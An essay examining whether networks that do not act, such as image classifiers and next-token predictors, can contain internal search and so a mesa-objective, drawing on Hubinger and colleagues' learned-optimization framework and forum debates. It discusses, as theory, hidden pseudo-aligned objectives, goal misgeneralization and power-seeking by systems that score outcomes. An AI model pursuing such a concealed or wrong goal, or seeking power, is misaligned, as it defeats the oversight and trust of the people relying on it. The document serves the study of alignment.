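# Internal Search in Networks That Do Not Act, and Whether It Gives Them a Mesa-Objective

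## Mesa-objectives, internal search and networks that do not act

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained machine learning model runs an optimization process of its own while computing its output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called such a model a mesa-optimizer and the criterion it optimizes its mesa-objective. Their main worry was that a model's mesa-objective might differ from the objective its programmers trained it on, and that the difference might stay hidden until the model met unfamiliar conditions. Most examples in this literature are agents, such as maze runners, cleaning robots and video game players. But the definition concerns a model's internal computation and does not require the model to act in an environment. It might also cover some of the many neural networks that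 do not act in any ordinary sense, such as those that label photographs or predict the next word of a text.

### Training as a search, and models that search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, which the network must turn into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Instead of writing rules about ears or whiskers, the programmers choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels, and an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, that repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

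Training is itself a search over all the possible settings of the weights, which are ranked by their loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. For a classifier, the base objective is a low loss. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for a numerical reward, it is generally the agent's expected total reward.

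Hubinger and colleagues needed a definition of "optimizer" that fits gradient descent and could also fit what it produces. On their definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates for those that score high on some objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The candidates can be plans, strategies or simply possible outputs. A planning program qualifies, and so does TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning network whose designers built a tree search over possible futures into its structure. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in networks that nobody designed to search, where gradient descent arrives at weights that implement a search because searching helps with the task.

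*Risks from Learned Optimization* chose *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, to describe optimization one level below the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm. The paper warns against thinking of it as a small agent inside the network, as the name suggests.

Programmers write the base objective down. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion the network uses to choose among its candidates. Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the two as a pair of nested maximizations:

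$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and π_θ is the policy they produce, meaning the network's full pattern of responses. On the left, training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. On the right, the network finds the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective (an idealization, since a real search will often miss the best policy). The mesa-objective does not appear on the left. Training compares only outputs on the training data, so it can select a network with any mesa-objective that yields good enough outputs there.

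Someone who could not look inside the network would have to infer an objective from its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective. Formally, it is whatever objective would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work backwards from behavior to a reward that would explain it. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective in this sense, even a brick, though the brick's is useless. An observer can always use a function that awards 1 for doing exactly what the object does and 0 for anything else.

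### The bottle cap

Definitions of optimization that consider only a system's effects can count things that don't seem to be optimizers, which is a reason to look inside the system. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives the standard example, which came from a conversation with the researcher Abram Demski. It criticizes definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. But a cap is a rigid object that some optimizer designed, and it does nothing that resembles optimizing. Filan adds the example of his own liver, in case a cap seems too simple to count. The liver is a complicated organ, and without it he would be dead and earn no money, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

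Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the bottle cap example and applied it to neural networks. The cap does no searching, even though the person who designed it searched through possible tools. They say the same of image classifiers, which training optimizes for low error but which "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". The words "in general" allow for exceptions, and the remark is a default expectation, since they did not examine the inside of any classifier to check it.

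In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger applied the same distinction to OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that the agents consist mostly of heuristics that training selected because they lead to wins, with little search and no very coherent mesa-objective, even though they look like they are trying to win. A lookup table is a more extreme example, since a large enough one could store every answer an optimizer would give and reproduce its behavior without comparing any options.

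Filan, who conducted the interview, raised the trickier case of a maze program that stores the path length in a variable named "my_utility" and passes it to a routine named "my_maximizer", which actually minimizes whatever it receives. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that its real objective is the negative of what the variable name suggests, and that an investigator whose tools could read the names but not the operations would be badly misled. Likewise, finding a stored quantity that looks like a goal in a trained network is little evidence of the network's objective until one knows how the rest of the network uses that quantity.

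There is also no agreed test for whether a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition. This, along with how little anyone could learn from a network's weights, made it hard to judge whether a given model was one. Filan, reviewing his own post later, knew of no definition that would let someone identify an optimizer by inspecting its mechanism.

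### Failing at the goal and failing at the task

Several objectives can score equally well on the same training data. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have given the same score throughout training. In new mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, the agent might reliably go to the blue door, or it might just as reliably go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues, who give this example, call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned when its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly beyond it. A change between the inputs a network trained on and those it later receives, such as the change from red doors to blue, is a distribution shift.

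The agent could also just blunder into walls, which is a different failure. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring the two on separate axes, one for whether a system's capabilities survive the shift and one for whether its objective does. The word "robustness" ordinarily covers both. Separating them implies that more robustness is not always better, because with some systems one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong thing.

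*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly past every obstacle and collected more penalties than if it had stood still, even though it could observe its past reward. It could still navigate well but was pursuing the wrong goal, a pattern the paper calls goal misgeneralization.

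*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern, with a simpler cause. An agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin could be anywhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

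Langosco and colleagues make the line between the two kinds of failure precise by asking which hypothesis better predicts the path a system takes, that it is an agent pursuing some reward or that it is a "device" carrying out a fixed policy. They call a failure goal misgeneralization when the agent hypothesis predicts better on average but the intended reward is low. This definition requires paths through an environment, and they admit that the two failures are difficult to distinguish in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples.

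In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader gave a misclassified image as an example of a pure capability failure, because a classifier contains no mesa-optimizer. Another asked why it was not a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. We cannot tell from the classifier's outputs alone which reader is right. *Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology* (2021) describes a more general problem. If the behavioral objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and the method treats all behavior as optimal, then no system can be incompetent at its own behavioral objective. The post ends up treating capability failures and objective failures as two ends of a spectrum.

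Knowledge of the internals would make the distinction clearer again. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two separate models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that evaluates those outcomes. Errors in the predictive model make the system less competent. If the evaluative model is biased, improving the predictive model can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

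By contrast, Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to a model's internals. On their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new setting, it could do the intended task with a little tuning but its behavior fits some other task. The model need not contain any representation of a goal, and the definition applies to any learned function from inputs to outputs. A network could therefore show goal misgeneralization in their sense without having a mesa-objective.

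### Networks that only map inputs to outputs

A non-agentic network is one that people train and use to map inputs to outputs, and whose outputs do not change any environment during training. An image classifier is a clear example, because the label it gives one photograph does not affect which photograph it receives next.

A next-token predictor receives text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training on this task, the text already contains the true next token, so a bad guess raises the loss but does not affect the text that follows. This changes somewhat when people use the model to write, because each token it produces becomes part of its input, and it changes much more if developers then train the model by reinforcement learning.

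The third example is a chess network that takes one position and outputs one move, without a separate search program. If training scores each answer against a recommended move for that position, the network maps boards to moves, much as a classifier maps pictures to labels. It is closer than the other two examples to a network that acts, because its moves change the board once somebody plays them. Where the training positions come from games that earlier versions of the network played, its outputs also have some influence on its own data. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a hand-written search might plausibly have to learn one for chess.

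They wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, but noted that optimization might in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system. Their list of things a system might search through includes plain outputs, so a predictor that scored several continuations internally and kept the best would seem to meet the definition as written.

Another reason to look for internal search is that language models can pick up a new pattern from examples in their input with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the work on GPT-3, an early large language model, with the view that this involves two loops: ordinary training adjusts the weights, and then, while the model is in use, an inner loop adapts its internal representations to the examples it has just read. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues,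 2025) described the mechanisms of in-context learning as still largely unknown.

Failures of in-context learning can look like misplaced goals. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher still handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when an expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it responded with "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This fits Gopher's behavior well, but leaves open whether anything inside Gopher compared candidate replies by such a criterion, since copying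 a pattern from the ten examples would produce the same behavior.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

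Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum sentence with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that changed the answer. A null result is harder to interpret because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, several redundant circuits may do the same job, or the copied value may not fit with the other activations in the new run.

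To establish a mesa-objective this way, researchers would have to find the candidates and their scores, then show that changing the scores changes which candidate comes out. Even that might not be enough. Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that they are ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If it is not necessary, a network made entirely of heuristics could still pursue a coherent objective. Search may also be insufficient, in which case a network could rank candidates every time it runs and still have nothing that deserves to count as a goal. Some critics want stricter conditions for this reason.

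With an agent, one can set that doubt aside for a while and watch where the agent goes, but a classifier or next-token predictor takes no actions to watch. Because the 2019 definition depends on internal structure, we can still ask whether a network that never acts can have a mesa-objective and, if so, whether that objective could be the wrong one.

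## The case that internal search is enough

Under the 2019 definition from Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor that scored several candidate predictions and returned the best would count as a mesa-optimizer, even if it never acted. On this structural view, whether a network qualifies depends only on the algorithm it runs, whether its output steers a robot or fills in a label.

A program can be very simple and still count as an optimizer. Hanada considers a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If *p* is the chance of heads on each toss, the probability of that result is 1140*p*¹⁷(1 − *p*)³. The maximum likelihood method estimates *p* as the value that maximizes this probability, which is 0.85. A program that tried many values of *p* and kept the best would be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, although it only turns a record of coin tosses into a number. A program that divided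 the number of heads by 20 would give the same answer, but it would not be an optimizer because it would not compare different values of *p*. A neural network could learn either method, and we could not tell which from its answers alone.

Gradient descent is a familiar optimizer that people do not normally call an agent, and in supervised training it does not influence the data it receives. But it must have an objective for the theory to work, because otherwise there would be no base objective for a mesa-objective to differ from. So if "objective" means the same thing for gradient descent and for the network it trains, the lack of an environment does not prevent a classifier from having one.

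*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* restates the definition formally, and this version does not require actions either. The base optimizer searches over functions that take an instance of a task and return an output or an action. One of these functions may compute its result by searching a second space for elements that score well on a second objective. These elements must correspond to outputs, but the definition lets the function's internal workings determine how. The elements that a text predictor searches over therefore need not be words. They could, for example, be hypotheses about who wrote the text, each implying a different prediction.

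None of this shows that training would produce such a predictor. A reader raised that question in a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the second in a series of forum posts in which Hubinger and colleagues also published their paper. The reader observed that the paper hardly discusses supervised learning. The closest it comes is a remark that mesa-optimizers could plausibly appear in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another is trained to tell it from real data. The reader suggested adding a note that a predictor could also become a mesa-optimizer if its training data were diverse enough, because the idea seems counterintuitive and AI researchers might overlook it.

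How likely this is depends on why training would favor search. Hubinger and colleagues explained the reasons mostly in terms of agents and environments, but those reasons may not depend on either.

### Diverse problems

Training produces a single set of weights that the network uses for every input, so any heuristic built into them has to work across many cases. A search at runtime only has to find a good answer to the current case. Tic-tac-toe does not need search, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and the best programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

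Hubinger and colleagues turned this thought into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates down to one. Training has *P* bits to spend. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a network that performs *x* bits of search every time it runs. The rest go into tuning the network's responses directly, and training has to divide them among *N* kinds of problem, which the model assumes need completely different responses. The best amount of search is

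$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P$$

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows, because a network that can search applies all *x* bits to each problem it is given.

The paper does not specify *f*. As an illustration, let the budget *P* be 100 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The total is then largest at *x* = *N*/2, up to a limit of *x* = 10, which uses the whole budget.

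| Kinds of problem (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*) | Tuning per problem | Total per problem | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two kinds of problem, search hardly helps. With twenty, it doubles what tuning alone could achieve.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the outputs change anything, so *N* can also be the number of distinct prediction problems. A next-token predictor has only one loss function, but to lower it, it must learn to continue recipes, court judgments, computer programs and records of chess games. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that restricting a system's task might make mesa-optimization less likely, but predicting arbitrary text is about as unrestricted as a task can be.

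It is much less clear how large *N* is for such a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition of *N* is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised the more serious problem that GPT-2, an early language model, did well across many tasks with the same prediction policy. Recipes and court judgments share a grammar and much of their vocabulary, so tuning that helps with one often helps with the other. If twenty topics overlap so much that they behave like two separate problems, the best *x* in the example falls from 10 to 1.

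The model also assumes that *f* does not depend on *N*, so a given amount of search is equally hard to build however varied the problems are. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Another reader called the assumption "blatantly false" for any realistic optimizer, since a useful search has to build on what training has already learned about the domain or it will repeat the same work. The reader added that the difficulty of searching depends on the structure of the problem. For example, no known method efficiently decides whether an arbitrary logical formula can be satisfied by some choice of true and false values, but fast methods exist for special cases, such as formulas made of clauses with at most two terms each. A co-author of the paper conceded that search is harder to build for some domains than for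 others, and defended only the weaker claim that domains differ more in how much search they need than in how hard it is to build.

Choosing *f*(*x*) = *x*² also assumes that training needs almost no bits to produce the first bits of search. If training had to use 20 bits before any search worked, the best *x* would be zero for up to eight kinds of problem, and search would help only with nine or more. Even then, training might not find the best *x*, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that mostly have to lower the loss, rather than comparing every value of *x*. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves anything.

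### Short programs

Training may also favor search because it is a compact way to produce complicated behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that receives a maze and must output a path through it. If the maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a general path-finding program. A training process that strongly favored short programs might therefore produce one that solves all mazes, even if it had trained on only one. The argument holds without an environment, since the system only has to output the path. It also holds without diverse data, although the data must have some structure, because a classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress.

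Training may favor compact solutions. Programmers often add penalties that discourage complicated settings of the weights, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without them. A compact algorithm may also fix fewer of the weights, leaving the others free to vary. More settings of the weights would then implement the algorithm, so training would be more likely to arrive at one of them.

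But a short program may require a very large network. A loop is short in a programming language because the computer can run the same lines repeatedly. A plain feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output, uses each weight only once, so it needs a separate copy of the loop's steps for every round. Consider a program that takes a number *n* of about a billion, tries every whole number *k* below *n*^0.7, and keeps the *k* whose square leaves the largest remainder when divided by *n*. The program is a few lines long but tries about two million candidates. A feedforward network that worked through the same loop would need a number of connections proportional to the number of candidates.

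The compression argument fits transformers, the design behind most language models, slightly better because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. But they process these positions in parallel, so within one pass any step that depends on an earlier step's result still needs a later layer. The argument fits recurrent networks much better because they use the same weights repeatedly and carry information forward each time.

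Hubinger and colleagues thought that penalizing a program's length would favor mesa-optimizers and that penalizing its running time would disfavor them. They also speculated that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logical circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A fixed number of layers strictly limits how long a network can compute, which weakens the case for finding long searches in an image classifier. But this limit comes from the architecture and applies equally to an agent that chooses each action with a feedforward network, so acting in an environment would not by itself give a network more time to search.

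### Predicting people who optimize

The paper's third argument is about predicting humans, and it fits text predictors better than most agents. People often choose what to do by comparing options, so a system that predicts them well may have to reason about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a system could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. They add that this could happen wherever humans generated the training data, even if the task does not explicitly involve modeling them. Humans wrote almost all the text that early language models learned from.

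In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader questioned whether being able to reason about optimization makes a system able to optimize. The reader pointed out that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't make a system able to photosynthesize. The reader was less certain about arithmetic, but thought the machinery for reasoning abstractly about it probably differs from the machinery for doing a particular sum. Optimization seems closer to arithmetic than to photosynthesis, since it is also a computation, and a predictor often needs the particular result. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a predictor needs more than the knowledge that strong players look for good moves. It has to come up with a good move somehow, and search is one way to do that.

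Another participant said "human modeling" could mean two things. A network might simulate a person's reasoning and use the result as information, or it might itself become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to reproduce what people write. A reader objected that in the first case the network contains an optimizer but is not one. The reply was that if all the machinery is learned and internal, the network can use it for prediction or for anything else. The participant who drew the distinction called the argument "pretty speculative" and expected it to apply mainly to tasks close to something distinctly human, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction.

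The objection has some force even on the paper's own terms. Suppose a network predicts a weak chess player's next move by simulating the player's search for a win. The simulated search looks for winning moves, but the network outputs the move the player would probably make, even if it is a blunder. Since the mesa-optimizer is the whole network, the search for a win would be only one step in its calculation, and the mesa-objective, if there is one, would be closer to accurate prediction. The human-modeling argument gives a good reason to expect search inside text predictors, but a weaker reason to expect them to have adopted the goals of the people they predict.

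### Tasks that seem to require search

Some supervised tasks seem to require search. Suppose a network receives the coefficients of a polynomial *P*(*x*) and must output the *x* between 0 and 1 where *P*(*x*) is largest. Its loss is the squared difference between the value of *P* at its answer and the true maximum, and there is no environment for it to act in. The maximum lies either at an end of the interval or at a point where the slope is zero. A simple rule finds it for a quadratic, but from degree six upwards no general formula using arithmetic and roots gives the points where the slope is zero. The network might instead try many values of *x* and keep the best, or start from a guess and repeatedly improve it. The forum user who proposed the task could not imagine a network doing it well without learning some kind of search. If the network did learn to search, it would have a mesa-objective,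 the value of whatever polynomial it received.

The network may only seem to search, because a large enough network could store approximate answers for many types of polynomial and interpolate between them. One proposed test compares the network's loss on easy and hard inputs, since stored answers should do much worse on polynomials that need careful optimization. A much higher loss on the hard polynomials would be only indirect evidence of stored answers, because a limited search might also fail on them.

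This task also differs from ordinary prediction because the network can check its own answers. A comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. The polynomial network can do this because its input contains everything it needs to score any *x*. A next-token predictor has a complete list of options in its vocabulary, but it cannot check which token comes next. To search, it would need a substitute criterion that it could compute from the text so far, such as how well a hypothesis fits the earlier words. Researchers have since looked for such criteria inside trained sequence predictors.

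A skeptic commenting on the post by Hubinger and colleagues argued that search might never be necessary, because "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance. Another commenter answered with a game built on SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits with no apparent pattern. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn a player adds A or B to the string, which is then replaced by its hash. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. A player who can compute the hash can check all 1,024 possible sequences of moves, but it is hard to see what heuristic could distinguish a promising position from a poor one.

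From a fixed start, the game has at most 1,023 positions where a player must move, so a network could memorize the right move for each. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which makes memorization impractical. That version is a strong counterexample to the claim that heuristics are always enough, but much weaker evidence about what training would produce. To search this game, a network would have to compute SHA-256 internally, and a partly correct version of the hash would be almost useless, so gradient descent would have difficulty learning it incrementally.

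The skeptic agreed that the game was an exception and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them. The other participant suggested that machine learning is itself a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The skeptic replied that humans learn reasonably well without searching, at least in the strict sense. The other participant disagreed and described watching a child play logic puzzles. At first the child used a lot of trial and error and often had to backtrack. With practice she began to recognize solutions early, sometimes at first sight, but she went back to trial and error when the puzzles became harder.

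The child's progress suggests that search and heuristics are not mutually exclusive. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes a similar point with the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably has no time for a sophisticated tree search and relies on heuristics, but many of those heuristics came from explicit searches in earlier games. The post argues that current models probably already do something like mesa-optimization in a messy, distributed way, and that researchers should look for heuristics mixed with search-like abilities instead of a clean tree search. This makes it more plausible that ordinary predictors contain some search, but it also makes the structural definition harder to apply, because that definition requires an explicitly represented objective and a messy mixture may not have one.

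The skeptic's main concern was that a network could have broad abilities that carry over to unfamiliar domains without dividing neatly into an objective and the capabilities that serve it. Such a network would have no single obvious objective to pursue when its inputs changed, even if parts of it compared candidates and kept the best.

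## Three stricter conditions for having an objective

Several critics of the structural definition accept that a network could compare candidates internally but deny that this would be enough to give it an objective. They have proposed three further conditions. One is that the objective must be separable, so that it could be replaced with another without changing the search machinery. Another is that the network must divide cleanly into an objective and the capabilities that serve it. Some critics also require the objective to concern outcomes in the world. These conditions come from different forum arguments, and a network could meet one and fail another.

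### Replacing the objective

The argument over separability started with *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which describes trained transformers as mesa-optimizers because they seem to fit a least-squares model to their input by gradient descent. A forum post about it, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, records that the user davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", and that another user, nostalgebraist, thought it was vacuous to call these networks optimizers.

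Nostalgebraist distinguished a program that takes any function *f* and returns its derivative from one that takes a number and returns the value of a fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. For example, a program that doubles its input computes the derivative of *x*², but it has no procedure for taking derivatives, so it can't compute the derivative of *x*³.

The same distinction applies to programs that learn. Suppose a program fits the line *y* = *wx* to some data by adjusting *w* after each example. If its criterion is half the squared error, ½(*wx* − *y*)², then one step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

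$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(wx - y)\,x$$

A program could contain this one line of arithmetic and nothing else. It would reduce the squared error, but nobody could tell it to reduce the absolute error |*wx* − *y*| instead, because that takes a different step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(wx - y)\,x$$

If *w* = 1, *x* = 2, *y* = 6 and η = 0.1, the first formula moves *w* to 1.8 and the second moves it to 1.2. Nostalgebraist thought one could probably build similar network layers for the absolute error, but these layers would also be tied to a single criterion. On this view, the transformers carry out "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed procedure, rather than applying a general method of gradient descent to squared error.

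Nostalgebraist insists on separability because otherwise any program optimizes something, in the same trivial way that a brick has a behavioral objective. The 2019 definition tries to exclude such cases by requiring the system to represent its objective explicitly, and nostalgebraist argued that these transformers fail that requirement. Separability can be read as a way to test it. On this reading, a system explicitly represents its objective if some part of the system could be swapped for a different objective.

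This test gives sensible answers for the simple programs discussed earlier. The program that tries many values of *p* for a coin passes, since someone could replace the likelihood formula and the same loop would maximize the replacement. The program that divides the number of heads by 20 fails because it contains no objective to replace. A network that finds the maximum of any polynomial by searching would pass most clearly, because each input gives it a new function to maximize. None of these programs acts in an environment, so a predictor could have a separable objective too.

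The post's author agreed with defining an optimizer as a search process that one can retarget, but was still confused about the details. The author asked whether three objectives would be enough, for example if a transformer could take gradient steps on the squared error, the absolute error or the largest single error, depending on its prompt. The author also asked about a case where no prompt could switch between these objectives, but an experimenter could by changing one parameter inside the network. A further question was how much of a circuit one could change before it became a new circuit. The author suggested that there may be no clear cutoff, as with most other definitions in the field, including that of "agent".

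The two formulas above show why this is difficult. They differ only in whether the error or its sign multiplies *x*. If a network computed the error in one layer and multiplied it by *x* in a later one, an experimenter could insert the sign function between the two layers and change nothing else, which looks like retargeting. Another network might compute the same step without isolating the error, and then the experimenter would have to rebuild most of it. Both networks would give the same outputs before any intervention. Separability therefore depends on how a network arranges its computation and comes in degrees.

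It also matters whether the network's own input can replace the criterion. If it can, the network has a flexible ability that it can use on new problems. If only an experimenter can replace it, the network will keep the same criterion whatever its input. Nostalgebraist made the related point that if language models learn from a prompt by working out what the objective is, a network with one built-in objective cannot explain how they do it. Such a network would be relevant if the models always took steps on the same objective, such as their usual prediction loss.

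### One objective for the whole network

A network could contain dozens of separable searches and still have no overall objective. The skeptic who doubted that realistic tasks require search used people as an example. A person might want a family and later decide to devote their life to public service because it is more fulfilling. People are often unsure what their goals are, and most rarely think about it, yet they can handle many unfamiliar situations. The skeptic suspected that an AI system like this might even be more efficient than one with two cleanly separated parts, but the evidence was mostly that humans and animals do not seem to have such parts.

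The earlier objection that a network might contain an optimizer without being one applies here, because a network may use its machinery for optimizing only when another part of the network activates it. One participant in a related discussion imagined an agent that sorts its situation into one of many types and runs a fixed routine for each. Some routines could involve a lot of search, such as computing the fastest route to Paris, but the search would be a tool, and if the agent misbehaved, the fault could lie in the program that controls when the search runs. A text predictor might likewise search for a route when continuing a travel guide but not search at all when continuing a poem.

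Another participant replied by describing an agent that follows three rules. If it is in pain, it cries and flails. If an attractive mate is straight ahead, it grins and moves forward. In every other situation, it searches for the action that would give it the most grandchildren. The first two rules hardly seem to stop it from being an optimizer. The participant later withdrew the objection, having misread the argument as being about agents with no search at all. But the example still suggests that whether a system is an optimizer or only contains one depends on how much of its behavior the search explains.

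This gives a reply to the clean-split condition. A participant in another discussion argued that optimization for a misaligned goal matters if it explains any sizeable part of a system's behavior, even if not all of it. Someone who pursued a dangerous goal only on weekdays would still be dangerous. But the reply is weaker for a predictor, where a search may only serve the prediction, like the simulated chess player's search for a win.

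Defenders of the search-based account also argue that an objective can have several parts. Suppose someone tells a person to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. A critic thought it unnatural to describe this person as maximizing one strange function covering both cases. A defender found such piecewise objectives natural and thought that researchers could read a fixed set of cases fairly easily. The critic answered that with enough special cases the description becomes empty, like saying that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the outputs its source code produces.

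Both have a point, and which is right about a given network depends on how many cases it takes to describe it. A description is useful if it has two cases and also predicts what the network will do with new inputs, but not if it has a thousand cases that restate the training data. The defender was more worried about systems whose optimization changes their objectives, which then affects how they optimize next. Humans seem to work this way, and it would be much harder to identify such a system's objective.

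The skeptic thought a network without a clean split might be more dangerous than one with it, because its objectives could change. Another participant asked how anyone could know that such a messy system was really following rules, since it might be like an unstrategic person who reads something on the internet and decides to become strategic. This participant suggested that if messy systems turned out to be no more efficient, developers could use transparency tools to push training towards systems with two cleanly separated parts. The skeptic was not sure this would be any safer.

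### Objectives about the world

A different objection grants that a network may have an objective, but says that most objectives are nothing to worry about. One critic gave the example of a network that internally optimizes

$$L(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$$

This function is lowest when *x* is √2 or −√2, and finding those numbers is harmless. The critic argued that the danger comes from objectives that score possible outputs by their real-world consequences. Power is useful for almost any goal that concerns the world, so a system that compares consequences may have a reason to seek it. A system that only minimizes *L* has no such reason, because its score depends on nothing outside the calculation.

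A text predictor that compared hypotheses about who wrote a passage might even have a separable objective, but it would not be evaluating how its prediction would affect anybody.

One reply objected that this standard is too strict because gradient descent, the theory's own base optimizer, would fail it. The critic answered that gradient descent could still count as an optimizer, but that the worry had mostly been about optimizers that choose by consequences. The critic added that training that never evaluates real consequences probably produces something that imitates its training data, which is useful but unlikely to be dangerous unless someone couples it to a separate optimizing process.

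After this exchange, the outcomes condition seems to work better as a condition for having a dangerous objective than for having an objective at all. A network that minimizes *L* has an objective in an ordinary sense, even if a dull one. An objective that does not concern outcomes can still lead to harm. If a medical classifier competently searched for the diagnosis that best fit the wrong criterion, it could hurt patients without representing them at all, because people would rely on its answers. The critic's point is that the classifier would have no reason to resist if people stopped relying on them.

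Very capable systems may be hard to build without objectives about outcomes. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Gillen describes giving up an earlier belief that people could build useful AI without goals. Language models had seemed useful without containing an algorithm that chooses actions for their results. Gillen still thinks this was roughly correct, but considers it a mistake to have extended it to useful superhuman capabilities. Gillen now argues that a system can overcome new obstacles only if it has some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes and chooses its actions for that reason. This argument is about getting things done in the world. It is less clear that it applies to a system that only has to predict, or that a predictor's inner goal could ever be about the world.

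### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to the work of Hubinger and colleagues, argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any of its candidates, receives feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only by its final choice. Gradient descent is an example, since it can pass through millions of bad settings of the weights without doing harm. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten routes and keep the best. It has to use its sensors to correct its course in flight, and each correction affects which positions it can reach next.

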